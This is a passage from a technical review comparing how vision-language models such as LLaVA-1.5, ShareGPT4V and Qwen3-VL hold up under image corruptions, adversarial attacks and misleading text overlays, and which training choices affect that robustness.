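| Image corruptions | 145,350 | 1 − average share of the score lost |
| Decision-based image attacks | about 26,700 | 1 − attack success rate |
| Text attacks | 89,100 | 1 − average share of the score lost |
| Bias questions | 55,000 | accuracy |

The corruptions are 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion at three strengths. The text attacks misspell, replace or remove words in the instructions, or add text to them. For both tests, the share of the score lost is the relative drop, averaged over the inputs. The bias questions, such as whether a profession is more suitable for men, have little to do with altered images.

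A decision-based attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's final answer. The attacker adds more and more random noise to the image until the answer scores zero, for up to 100 tries. The attacker then uses three methods, PAR, Boundary and SurFree, to look for a smaller change that still works, within a total of 1,500 queries.

The success rate is the same for all three methods because the first stage determines it. The attack also has no fixed perturbation budget, so a model that fails only under heavy noise gets the same robustness score as one that fails under very light noise. The team reports the size of the final perturbation separately, as the Euclidean distance between the two images. The attack is unlike the gradient attacks in the earlier comparisons, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would withstand APGD.

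### More trained parameters, weaker corruption scores

The number of trained parameters ranges from 3.1 million in MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained a single layer between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, to 7.5 billion in ShareGPT4V. The B-AVIBench team sorted ten of the models into six groups. These are the group averages, worked out from the scores of the individual models:

| Trained parameters | Models | Corruptions | Decision-based | Text | Bias |
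|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1M | MiniGPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 28M | PandaGPT | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 107M | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, VPGTrans | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 2.2B | MoE-LLaVA | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 7B | LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5, InternLM-XComposer | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 7.5B | ShareGPT4V | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The corruption column supports the team's claim that models with more trained parameters are less robust to corruptions. The team also reports that scores on the bias questions tend to rise with the number of trained parameters.

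However, the analysis leaves out four of the 14 models, and including them weakens the pattern. Otter has 1.3 billion trained parameters and ties for the best corruption score, 0.93. LLaMA-Adapter V2 has only 63 million and scores 0.86, near the bottom. The other two are OpenFlamingo-V2 (63 million, 0.91) and mPLUG-owl (388 million, 0.83). A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The rank correlation between trained parameters and corruption score is about −0.72 for the ten models in the analysis and −0.47 for all 14. With 14 models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

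The models also differ in their encoders, language models and data, and the team acknowledges that it could not strictly control for these differences. Most of the models with billions of trained parameters belong to the LLaVA family or follow its recipe, so any other effect of that recipe on corruption scores would look like an effect of the number of trained parameters.

The same problem affects the comparison of adapters, the parts that developers add or train to connect images to the language model. The type of adapter made little difference to scores on corruptions or text attacks among models built on Vicuna, but scores varied more among models built on LLaMA. Most adapter types have only one model, so any effect of the adapter can't be separated from the effects of the model's other features.

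The amount of training data had no clear relationship with robustness. On decision-based attacks, VPGTrans scored 0.42 with 13.8 million training examples, InstructBLIP scored 0.49 with 145 million, and mPLUG-owl scored 0.19 with 204 million. The team suspects that the quality and content of the data matter more than the amount.

### LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V

The claim about the encoder depends on the last two rows of the table. ShareGPT4V has 7.5 billion trained parameters instead of 7 billion because its developers trained the encoder too. Its score is 0.07 higher than the 7B group's on decision-based attacks and 0.04 higher on text attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training the encoder improves robustness to both.

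But the 7B group averages three very different models. The original LLaVA scores 0.37 on decision-based attacks, while InternLM-XComposer, which has a larger encoder and a different language model, scores 0.61. LLaVA-1.5 is a much better match for ShareGPT4V because both have a CLIP ViT-L encoder with 336-pixel input, a small connector and a 7B Vicuna language model, but LLaVA-1.5's encoder stayed frozen.

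| | LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | mPLUG-owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | frozen | trained | trained |
| Trained parameters | 7B | 7.5B | 388M |
| Image corruptions | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Decision-based attacks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Text attacks | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Bias questions | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The first two models are within 0.02 of each other on every test. On decision-based attacks, they differ by 0.01. Even if all 2,550 questions had counted equally, the margin of error would be nearly 0.03. The attack succeeded less often on ShareGPT4V in two of the five kinds of task, more often in two and equally often in one.

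ShareGPT4V does seem slightly more robust when measured by the size of the perturbation the attacker needed. The average distance after the SurFree stage was 4.37 for ShareGPT4V and 3.73 for LLaVA-1.5. Nearly all of this gap comes from the 150 images that test whether a model reports objects that aren't there. On the other four kinds of task, the averages are 2.60 for ShareGPT4V and 2.54 for LLaVA-1.5.

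Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the encoder caused it, because ShareGPT4V also had different training data, including a large set of captions made for it. Better data alone could raise its scores, particularly since models with higher clean scores tended to do better on decision-based attacks.

The other model with a trained encoder is mPLUG-owl, which the team left out of the analysis of trained parameters. It has the lowest corruption score of all 14 models and the second-lowest score on decision-based attacks. With it included, the two models with a trained encoder average 0.39 on decision-based attacks, compared with 0.50 for the twelve with a frozen one. This is weak evidence that training the encoder reduces robustness, because mPLUG-owl also has a different language model, a different connector and smaller input images. ShareGPT4V's results are equally weak evidence that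 training the encoder improves robustness.

### A model can come first on one test and last on another

A claim that training some module makes a model "more robust" means little unless the reader knows which attack the researchers used. MiniGPT-4 ties for first on corruptions (0.93) but comes last on decision-based attacks (0.09), while OpenFlamingo-V2 comes first on decision-based attacks (0.86) but last on text attacks (0.49).

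Unstable answers would help explain MiniGPT-4's two scores. The corruption test averages over many images, so random changes for better and worse partly cancel out. The decision-based attacker gets up to 100 tries at each image and needs only one bad answer. If a model gave a useless answer 5% of the time regardless of the image, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. The size of the noise fits this explanation, since the average distance after the PAR stage on visual perception tasks was 1.7 for MiniGPT-4 and 24.6 across all the models. B-AVIBench didn't test the explanation, which could be done by asking each question 100 times with the original image.

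OpenFlamingo-V2 may have ranked first because of the opposite problem, since it seems to answer yes to almost everything. On the yes-or-no bias questions, it was nearly always right about whether an image showed violence or other unsafe content, where the correct answer was yes. It was right only 4% of the time on questions about race, such as whether the person in the picture could be poor. If it also answered yes to almost everything on the object-hallucination task, where attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, the attacker was trying to change answers that didn't depend on the image.

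### Experiments on a single model

Several studies change how much of one model they train and then test it on unusual inputs. They avoid B-AVIBench's main weakness, but none of them uses gradient-based attacks on the images.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared full fine-tuning with methods that train a small number of added parameters, under image and text corruptions. Full fine-tuning usually scored higher on clean inputs. However, a single adapter (a small network inserted into the model) kept a larger share of its score under corruption, except on GQA, a question set that tests spatial reasoning. Adding more parameters to the small methods didn't reliably make them more robust and sometimes made them less so. This agrees with the B-AVIBench pattern for corruptions, and the evidence is better because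 the methods are compared on the same underlying model.

Training more parameters still helped when the questions changed as well as the images, but by less than on ordinary data. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) reports results for PaliGemma-3B after training on a tenth of VQAv2. On ordinary VQAv2 questions, linear probing, which trains only a final layer, reached 86.8%, and full fine-tuning reached 95.8%. Across test sets with unfamiliar images, questions or answers, they averaged 47.8% and 49.3%, so full fine-tuning's lead shrank from 9 points to 1.5.

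In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024), the lead shrank less. PaliGemma-3B trained with LoRA beat linear probing by 8 points on VQAv2 and by 7 on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool models. It also led by 5 to 7 points on two test sets with edited images.

How far training moves the weights may matter more than how many it can move. Selective projection decay (SPD) trains the same parameters as ordinary fine-tuning but pulls them back toward their starting values at certain steps, whereas freezing an encoder keeps its weights at those values throughout. In the *FRAMES-VQA* test with full fine-tuning, adding SPD left the score on ordinary questions at 95.8% and raised the score on the unfamiliar sets by 4 points, to 53.4%.

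In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating individual modules. They froze different parts of MiniVLA-OFT, a small robot model with two vision encoders, and trained the rest on recordings of a robot arm. The table gives the model's success rates in simulation, first on the usual tasks and then with changes to what the robot sees.

| Frozen encoders | Usual tasks (%) | Visual changes (%) |
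|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.3 |

Freezing one encoder instead of training both greatly improved the model's scores, by about the same amount on the usual tasks as on those with visual changes. The visual changes hardly lowered any of the scores, so freezing made the robot more competent, but there was almost no loss of robustness to prevent. Freezing both encoders was less useful than freezing either one alone, which an ablation that froze only one at a time would miss.

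The language model has to adapt, however. When Huang and colleagues froze it instead of the encoders, the success rate fell to zero on the usual tasks and to 1.3% with visual changes. They recommend keeping the encoders close to their original weights without freezing them, since no pattern of freezing worked on every benchmark. Their results contradict *VLM4VLA*, where freezing the encoder roughly halved the score on similar tasks. The two studies used different models and training recipes, so even among robot models, freezing the encoder can help or hurt.

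### The missing experiment

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that varies only which modules of a vision-language model receive ordinary training and then tests the resulting models with gradient-based attacks. Malik and colleagues compared different choices of module, but included attacked images in the training. Two recent studies that include corruptions train only the connector. Lee and colleagues did this with GLM-5.3, and *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) describes a similar design with DINOv3 as the encoder. Neither can show what happens when training changes the encoder.

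A suitable experiment could start from one encoder and one language model, and train five versions on the same data:

| Version | Encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | frozen | trained | frozen |
| B | frozen | trained | LoRA |
| C | frozen | trained | trained |
| D | trained | trained | frozen |
| E | trained | trained | trained |

Comparing C with E gives the effect of training the encoder when the language model can adapt, and comparing A with D gives the effect when it can't. Comparing A, B and C gives the effect of training more of the language model. Each version needs at least three random seeds, and the researchers should tune the encoder's learning rate separately, because a rate that suits the connector could easily ruin a pretrained encoder.

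They would then attack every version directly with a method as strong as APGD-Ensemble, and separately with adversarial images made on the original public encoder. If training the encoder protects a model only by making it different from the public copy, E will beat C on the images made on the public encoder but not under direct attack. Scores near zero under direct attack would hide any differences, so the budgets should include some well below 8/255. Measuring how far the trained encoder's features have moved from the original's on ordinary images would also help, since a tiny movement could explain why training had no effect.

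Part of this can be done without training, because Karamcheti and colleagues released the weights of every model they trained for their study, including some with frozen encoders and some with trained ones. Those models share their data and starting weights, so they make a much better comparison than LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V.

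## Which parts should be trained when attacks are included in the training?

Which parts to train depends on the vision encoder. An ordinary CLIP encoder needs to be trained on attacked images itself, because training only the connector and language model on them does not improve robustness and badly damages ordinary performance. If the encoder is already robust, it seems better to freeze it and train the connector and language model. Most of the evidence comes from the June 2026 paper by Malik and colleagues, which tested nearly every combination of trained parts on LLaVA-1.5-7B but left out an important one.

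### Three options

Training only the encoder, as FARE and Sim-CLIP do, takes fairly little compute because it doesn't need a large language model, and several models can use the same robust encoder. Freezing the encoder and instruction-tuning the model on attacked images (adversarial instruction tuning) takes more compute because each attacked image requires several passes through the whole model. Training all three parts on attacked images gives the model the most freedom to adapt, so one might expect it to work best.

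### Starting from an ordinary encoder

Malik's team first tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA model with the standard CLIP encoder, which stayed frozen. The table compares this model with one trained ordinarily and one also trained on attacked images in LLaVA's first stage, where only the connector learns. It also covers the same three versions with AdvXLCLIP-L, the robust encoder of the same size. Caption scores are averages over two data sets and question scores over four. The attacks are at 8/255.

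| Encoder (frozen) | Stages with attacked images | Captions, unaltered | Captions, APGD | Captions, APGD-Ensemble | Questions, unaltered (%) | Questions, APGD-Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| CLIP | second | 54.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 36.6 | 0 |
| CLIP | both | 60.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 38.6 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | none | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | second | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
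| AdvXLCLIP-L | both | 89.3 | 62.2 | 42.0 | 48.8 | 30.7 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial instruction tuning nearly halved the caption score on unaltered images, cut question-answering accuracy by 18 points, and gave no protection against attacks. Scores under APGD-Ensemble were already close to zero without it, so the loss of robustness is visible only under single APGD, where the caption score fell from 5.1 to 1.8 and question-answering accuracy from 12.5% to 5.9%. Using attacked images in both stages did slightly less harm but still gave no protection.

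Malik and colleagues suggest that adversarial training destabilises the link between images and text when the features are fragile. A rough bound shows why training the later parts has so little to work with:

rise in loss ≤ K × D, where D = max ‖V(x + δ) − V(x)‖ over all δ within the budget

D is the furthest that an attacker can move the encoder's features, and K is the steepest rate at which the loss rises as the features move. Training the connector and language model can reduce K, but D depends only on the frozen encoder. If D is very large, K has to become very small, and the easiest way to do that is to make the answer depend less on the image.

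This would explain why the model became so much worse on unaltered images. An easy check would be to ask the adversarially trained model the same questions without the images. If its accuracy hardly changed, that would mean it had learned to rely mostly on the questions.

### Starting from a robust encoder

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under APGD-Ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2%, with gains of about 5 points on three of the four data sets and 2 on TextVQA. With 500 questions from each set, the margin of error for the overall difference is a little under 3 points, so the gain is probably real, although each version was trained only once. The caption score rose by just 1.9 points.

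Scores on unaltered images fell by 2.4 points on questions and, according to the paper, 4.0 on captions. The drop on captions may be larger, because an appendix gives scores of 112.8 for COCO and 64.8 for Flickr30k. These average 88.8 rather than the paper's 92.1, which would make the drop about 7 points.

Adding attacked images to the first stage wasn't worth the extra computation. It lowered the caption score under APGD-Ensemble by 1.5 points and raised question-answering accuracy by 0.5. The rise came entirely from VizWiz, and accuracy on the other three question sets fell slightly. This fits the earlier evidence that the first stage contributes little.

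Strengthening the training attacks from three PGD steps, the team's default, to five didn't help either. The score fell from 43.5 to 42.7 on captions and from 30.2% to 29.8% on questions. A single step gave 42.1 and 27.3%, so most of the benefit for questions requires more than one step.

*Double Visual Defense*, the 2025 study that produced the ΔCLIP encoder, also added adversarial instruction tuning after the encoder's adversarial training. Malik's team notes that in concurrent work, as in its own, this kind of training failed with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

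### Updating the robust encoder makes things worse

Malik and colleagues then unfroze AdvXLCLIP-L during adversarial instruction tuning, so that all three parts learned from the attacked images. Performance on unaltered images improved slightly, but robustness fell. These are the average caption scores:

| Training on attacked images | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
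| None after the encoder's own pretraining | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Connector and language model | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 |
| All three parts | 79.4 | 59.3 | 35.1 |

The model with an updated encoder did worse than the model without adversarial instruction tuning. Training more of the model on attacked images therefore removed some of the encoder's existing robustness. Extending this training to both stages recovered very little, and the caption score under APGD-Ensemble was 36.8.

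Question-answering accuracy under APGD-Ensemble was also lower when the encoder was updated than when it was frozen. It was 39.2% rather than 42.8% on VQAv2, and 14.8% rather than 18.4% on TextVQA.

Updating the encoder does more harm under stronger attacks. At 4/255, the budget used in training, it lowered the score by only 1.7 points compared with keeping the encoder frozen. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, it lowered the score by 8.3 points. The encoder may have adapted to the three-step attacks in the instruction data and lost some of its resistance to stronger ones. AdvXLCLIP-L had already trained on far more attacked images than LLaVA's instruction tuning provides.

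That explanation suggests the problem could be specific to this recipe. A much lower learning rate for the encoder might preserve its robustness, as might a penalty for changing its original features. The ablation shows that simply unfreezing a robust encoder is a bad idea, but it doesn't rule out improving one inside a vision-language model in some other way.

### Training only the encoder

The encoder-only methods start from ordinary CLIP and need to update the encoder. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) trained the encoder inside a small vision-language model and then moved it to larger ones.

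AdPO borrows from preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The preferred answer here is the model's own description of an ordinary image, so nobody has to label anything. The rejected answer is its description of an attacked version. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′)] ) − λ log π(y⁺|x′)

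where x is the ordinary image, x′ the attacked one, y⁺ and y⁻ the two descriptions, π the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy of the original. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first part rewards the model for keeping its usual description of the ordinary image and for making the faulty description of the attacked image less likely. The last part rewards it for giving the usual description when the image has been attacked.

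This training changes only the CLIP ViT-L encoder. Gradients pass through a language model with just 450 million parameters, whose weights stay fixed. Liu and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, then put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenFlamingo-9B without retraining either model. The table gives scores on unaltered images, followed by scores under a 100-step APGD attack at 4/255. All the adversarially trained encoders were also trained with a budget of 4/255.

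| Encoder | LLaVA, COCO | LLaVA, VQAv2 (%) | OpenFlamingo, COCO | OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0 | 79.7 / 1.1 | 48.5 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 66.9 / 21.6 | 44.8 / 21.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 74.1 / 22.8 | 46.1 / 21.0 |
| AdPO | 109.2 / 47.8 | 70.0 / 32.4 | 77.1 / 25.9 | 47.5 / 21.9 |

An encoder trained to resist attacks with a 450-million-parameter language model kept much of that resistance when paired with one about 15 times as large. The encoder also worked in OpenFlamingo. This is useful to anyone who lacks the compute for adversarial training with a 7B language model. But the table compares AdPO with other encoder-only methods, not with an encoder trained inside the 7B model, so it doesn't show whether training with the smaller language model reduced robustness.

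AdPO's advantage is clearest for captions and on unaltered images. On attacked VQAv2 images, it led FARE by only 1.9 points, well within the margin of error for 500 images. On TextVQA, it scored slightly lower than FARE in LLaVA (10.1% versus 10.9%).

Training against larger perturbations did not always help. In LLaVA, AdPO trained at 4/255 scored higher on COCO under attack at 4/255 than AdPO trained at 2/255 (47.8 versus 40.7). In OpenFlamingo, the version trained at 2/255 scored higher on all four data sets, including COCO (29.4 versus 25.9). The best perturbation size for training may therefore depend on the model that uses the encoder.

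Malik and colleagues tested AdPO in LLaVA with the APGD-Ensemble attack. AdPO again beat FARE, but both were far less robust than models with a web-scale robust encoder. A better loss function apparently can't make up for much shorter adversarial training.

### What the encoder learns from

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, also trained only the encoder, but on COCO photographs with captions. Their method, DAFT, combines FARE's loss with one based on the captions:

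max( cos(v, t⁻) − cos(v, t⁺) + 0.2, 0 )

Here v is the attacked image's feature vector, t⁺ is the vector of its caption, and t⁻ is the vector of the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The loss is zero when the right caption matches the image better than the wrong one by at least 0.2. CLIP's text encoder, which produces the caption vectors, stays frozen.

The team retrained the competing methods on COCO too, so all the encoders learned from the same photographs. Here are the results in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with attacks similar to APGD-Ensemble and 1,000 examples from each data set:

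| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, unaltered (%) | Questions, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

DAFT, which adds captions to FARE's loss, scored 2.1 points higher than FARE on attacked captions but 1.9 points lower on unaltered ones, so it is closer to a different trade-off than a clear improvement.

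In an ablation at 2/255, training with only FARE's part of the loss gave a caption score under attack of 39.2, training with only the caption part gave 30.1, and training with both gave 41.5. Keeping FARE's part but replacing the captions with category labels gave only 26.3. All four versions trained the same parameters on the same images, so what the encoder learns to match can matter a great deal even when the trained module stays the same.

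The choice of training images also matters. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained CLIP on a million captioned web images, using the same kind of matching task as CLIP's original training. They compared this method, AdvFLYP, with PMG-AFT, which trains on labelled ImageNet pictures. At 1/255, PMG-AFT reached 39.4% accuracy on ImageNet itself, compared with 31.2% for AdvFLYP. AdvFLYP was slightly more accurate on each of four collections of unusual images of familiar objects, such as sketches and paintings. Increasing the web data from 100,000 to a million images raised AdvFLYP's average accuracy under attack on 14 other data sets from 31.8% to 37.7%.

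### Training more parameters doesn't necessarily help

Xing and colleagues also varied which parts of CLIP they trained. The attacks change only the images, which CLIP's text encoder never processes. The team used ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP than LLaVA's, and reported average classification accuracy over the 14 data sets. The attack was AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Trained parts of CLIP | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) |
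|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 55.8 | 37.7 |
| Vision encoder and text encoder | 53.8 | 33.9 |
| Everything | 54.0 | 33.8 |

Training the text encoder as well made both scores worse. The team's explanation is that the text vectors work best as fixed targets. If they can change too, training may distort them to fit attacked images, and they then match ordinary images less well. The result shows that training a part the attacker never touches can reduce robustness. It isn't evidence about the language model in LLaVA, which does a very different job from CLIP's text encoder.

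*AdvLoRA* (2024) adversarially trained small LoRA matrices instead of a model's full weights and found that their rank, which determines how many parameters LoRA adds, had little effect. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × r parameters at rank r, or about 66,000 at rank 8 and 262,000 at rank 32. If a fourfold increase like this makes no real difference, the number of trained parameters doesn't limit robustness there.

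The experiments on whole models support the same conclusion. AdPO trained only the encoder, which has about 300 million parameters, and raised LLaVA's COCO score at 4/255 from 3.1 to 47.8. Malik's team trained the connector and a LoRA supplement to the 7B language model, and with ordinary CLIP the score at 4/255 fell from 12.9 to 4.1. (The two papers used different training data and attacks, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.)

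### Can an ordinary encoder stay frozen after all?

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that an ordinary CLIP encoder needs retraining. It argues that robustness comes mainly from the encoder's first layers and that changing the deeper ones does harm.

One study replaced the layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder with FARE's, one after another from the input onwards. Replacing just the first layer, which turns squares of pixels into vectors, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from zero to 55.0% on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little. On a set of flower photographs, replacing the deeper layers gradually lowered both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack.

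FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, where much of an attacker's noise lies. The attention part that follows gives nearly the same output for any image. Its output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP.

Their defence, R-Adapt, imitates both effects without changing any of CLIP's weights. It blurs the image slightly and then replaces the output h of the first attention part with

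h′ = αA + βh

where A is a fixed matrix. In the basic version, α is 1.2 and β is 0, so this part of the encoder gives the same output for every image. Information about the image still gets through, because each block also passes its input directly to the next step. The team can obtain A from a plain white image without any training, or tune it on 2,000 attacked images.

In the reported results over 16 data sets, the tuned version scored 67.0% on unaltered images and 57.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Ordinary CLIP scored 69.8% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. FARE scored lower than the tuned version on both, at 56.2% and 52.8%.

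There is good reason to doubt that the attacks were strong enough. FARE lost only 3.4 points in this test. When Wang and colleagues attacked their version of FARE with AutoAttack at the same budget, it lost 36.7 points, falling from 58.3% to 21.6%. Differences in the data sets and in FARE's training images are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the loss.

The results also show two patterns that the literature on gradient masking treats as warning signs. At a budget of 4/255, the training-free version of R-Adapt had 39.2% accuracy under PGD but 48.4% under APGD, which is normally the stronger attack. Under Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

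The adversarial images may have been poorly matched to the models. For example, images made for ordinary CLIP would severely disrupt CLIP and barely affect FARE, which is the pattern in these results. If so, the layer experiment has the same weakness, since replacing CLIP's first layer might be enough to disrupt an attack designed for the original. Computing a new attack against each hybrid encoder, with the blur and the fixed matrix included in the gradient, would settle this.

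Nie and colleagues also tested R-Adapt in LLaVA against an attack at 16/255 designed to make the model mistake one object for another. Without a defence, the model's captions still identified the original object in 21.3% of images. This rose to 85.3% with a matrix tuned at 16/255, but only to 38.7% with one tuned at 4/255. The attack is more limited than an untargeted APGD attack, which reduces an undefended LLaVA's score to almost nothing, so these results can't show that a frozen CLIP encoder is safe from determined attackers.

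### Why both pieces of advice can be right

"Train only the encoder" and "freeze the encoder" sound contradictory, but they apply to different starting points. These are the average caption scores from Malik and colleagues after adversarial instruction tuning, under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255:

| Starting encoder | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0 | not tested |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 43.5 | 35.1 |

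An attacker can change an ordinary encoder's features a lot, and only training the encoder can reduce that change, so even brief adversarial training of the encoder is a large improvement. A robust encoder already limits the change, so the connector and language model can learn to handle what remains. Training a robust encoder further adds little and can undo some of the robustness it gained from earlier training.

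The untested combination would show whether an ordinary encoder can become robust when it is trained with the rest of the model during instruction tuning. AdPO comes closest, since it trains an ordinary CLIP encoder through a language model, but it keeps the language model fixed. If training all three parts together worked as well as AdPO, developers could skip the separate encoder stage. Joint training seems unlikely to match web-scale adversarial training, because instruction datasets are much smaller.

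Attack strength also affects the comparison. Liu et al. and Wang et al. tested their encoders in LLaVA at attack strengths of 2/255 and 4/255. At those strengths, updating a robust encoder did almost no harm in Malik's experiments. Someone who tested only up to 4/255 could reasonably conclude that freezing the encoder makes little difference.

### The cost on unaltered images

The table shows how much each method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on unaltered images, compared with ordinary CLIP in the same study. The studies used different samples and prompts, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

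| Method | Parts trained on attacked images | COCO (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdPO, trained at 2/255 | encoder | −1.2 | −2.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| AdPO, trained at 4/255 | encoder | −6.3 | −4.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| FARE | encoder | −13.1 | −6.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| TeCoA | encoder | −27.2 | −11.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| DAFT | encoder | −16.3 | −10.0 | Wang and colleagues |
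| AdvXLCLIP-L | encoder, at web scale | −1.0 | −3.1 | Malik and colleagues |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | encoder, then connector and language model | −8.5 | −7.8 | Malik and colleagues |
| CLIP with adversarial instruction tuning | connector and language model | −43.9 | −26.5 | Malik and colleagues |

Web-scale adversarial training of the encoder reduces clean performance the least relative to the protection it gives. ΔCLIP had a similarly small loss of 1.6 points on COCO. These encoders are expensive to produce, but anyone can download AdvXLCLIP-L and build a model around it with ordinary training.

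Whether to add adversarial instruction tuning depends on how likely an attack is. On VQAv2, it raised AdvXLCLIP-L's accuracy under the APGD-Ensemble attack from 37.6% to 42.8% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 72.4% to 67.6%. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so on this test the tuning raises overall accuracy only if at least about half of the images are attacked.

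## Do larger models cope better with ordinary image changes and misleading text?

Larger models don't reliably cope better with ordinary image changes. In one study, they often changed their answers more than smaller models did. In another, larger models in two families lost slightly less accuracy on an easy test, while in a third family they lost more on a hard one. Results for misleading text are also mixed. The largest models in two families were much better at ignoring a false label beside an object, but models that read well can be easier to redirect with written instructions.

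None of these tests has an attacker who searches for the most damaging change, so they bear on adversarial robustness only indirectly. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B with and without such an attacker in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. The model changed its answer 7.9% of the time when they shifted, cropped, rescaled, rotated or wrote on images, and on 95% of images when they attacked it with PGD at 8/255.

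### Changed answers in three families

Wani's team tested eight models, mainly on SEEDBench, a set of four-option questions about images. They made 24 versions of each image: eight sideways shifts and eight crops or paddings, all of at most 16 pixels; three rescalings; two 30-degree rotations; and three text overlays, such as "Answer is B". The text always named an option the model had not chosen. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, the flip rate for the text overlays, and the share of images for which at least one version changed the model's answer.

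| Model | Accuracy (%) | Text-overlay flips (%) | Images with any flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7 | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4 | 27.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1 | 34.3 | 54.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0 | 20.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0 | 31.6 | 67.1 |

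The team concludes that robustness doesn't improve with size. The table supports that, but gives less support to the stronger claim that robustness declines with size. Qwen3-VL-8B is as accurate as the 4B model but flips about as often as the 2B model, so the 4B model looks more like an exception than part of a trend.

The trend is clearer on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. Text overlays changed 25.4% of answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, 48.8% from the 4B model and 38.5% from the 8B model. The rate rose with model size from 8.6% to 12.6% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 20.2% to 31.8% in Gemma 3.

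In Gemma 3, the increase on SEEDBench isn't limited to overlays that name an answer:

| Change to the image | Gemma 3 4B, flips (%) | Gemma 3 12B, flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Rotation | 17.3 | 25.9 |
| Empty box | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Box with random characters | 12.4 | 19.8 |
| Box with "Answer is ..." | 20.3 | 31.6 |

Every rate is at least 49% higher for the larger model, so following the text can't be the only cause. On MMMU, though, shifts flipped 7.9% of the 4B model's answers and 8.8% of the 12B model's, which is almost no difference.

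The share of images with any flip can't be compared across families, because a model that receives more versions of an image has more chances to change its answer. The published counts for Gemma 3 4B include the empty boxes and random characters, which makes 30 versions per image instead of 24.

### Why the 32B model scored only 44%

Wani and colleagues didn't ask the models to write their answers. They computed how probable each model found each option as a reply, and took the most probable one:

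answer = arg max over options o of log P(o | image, question)

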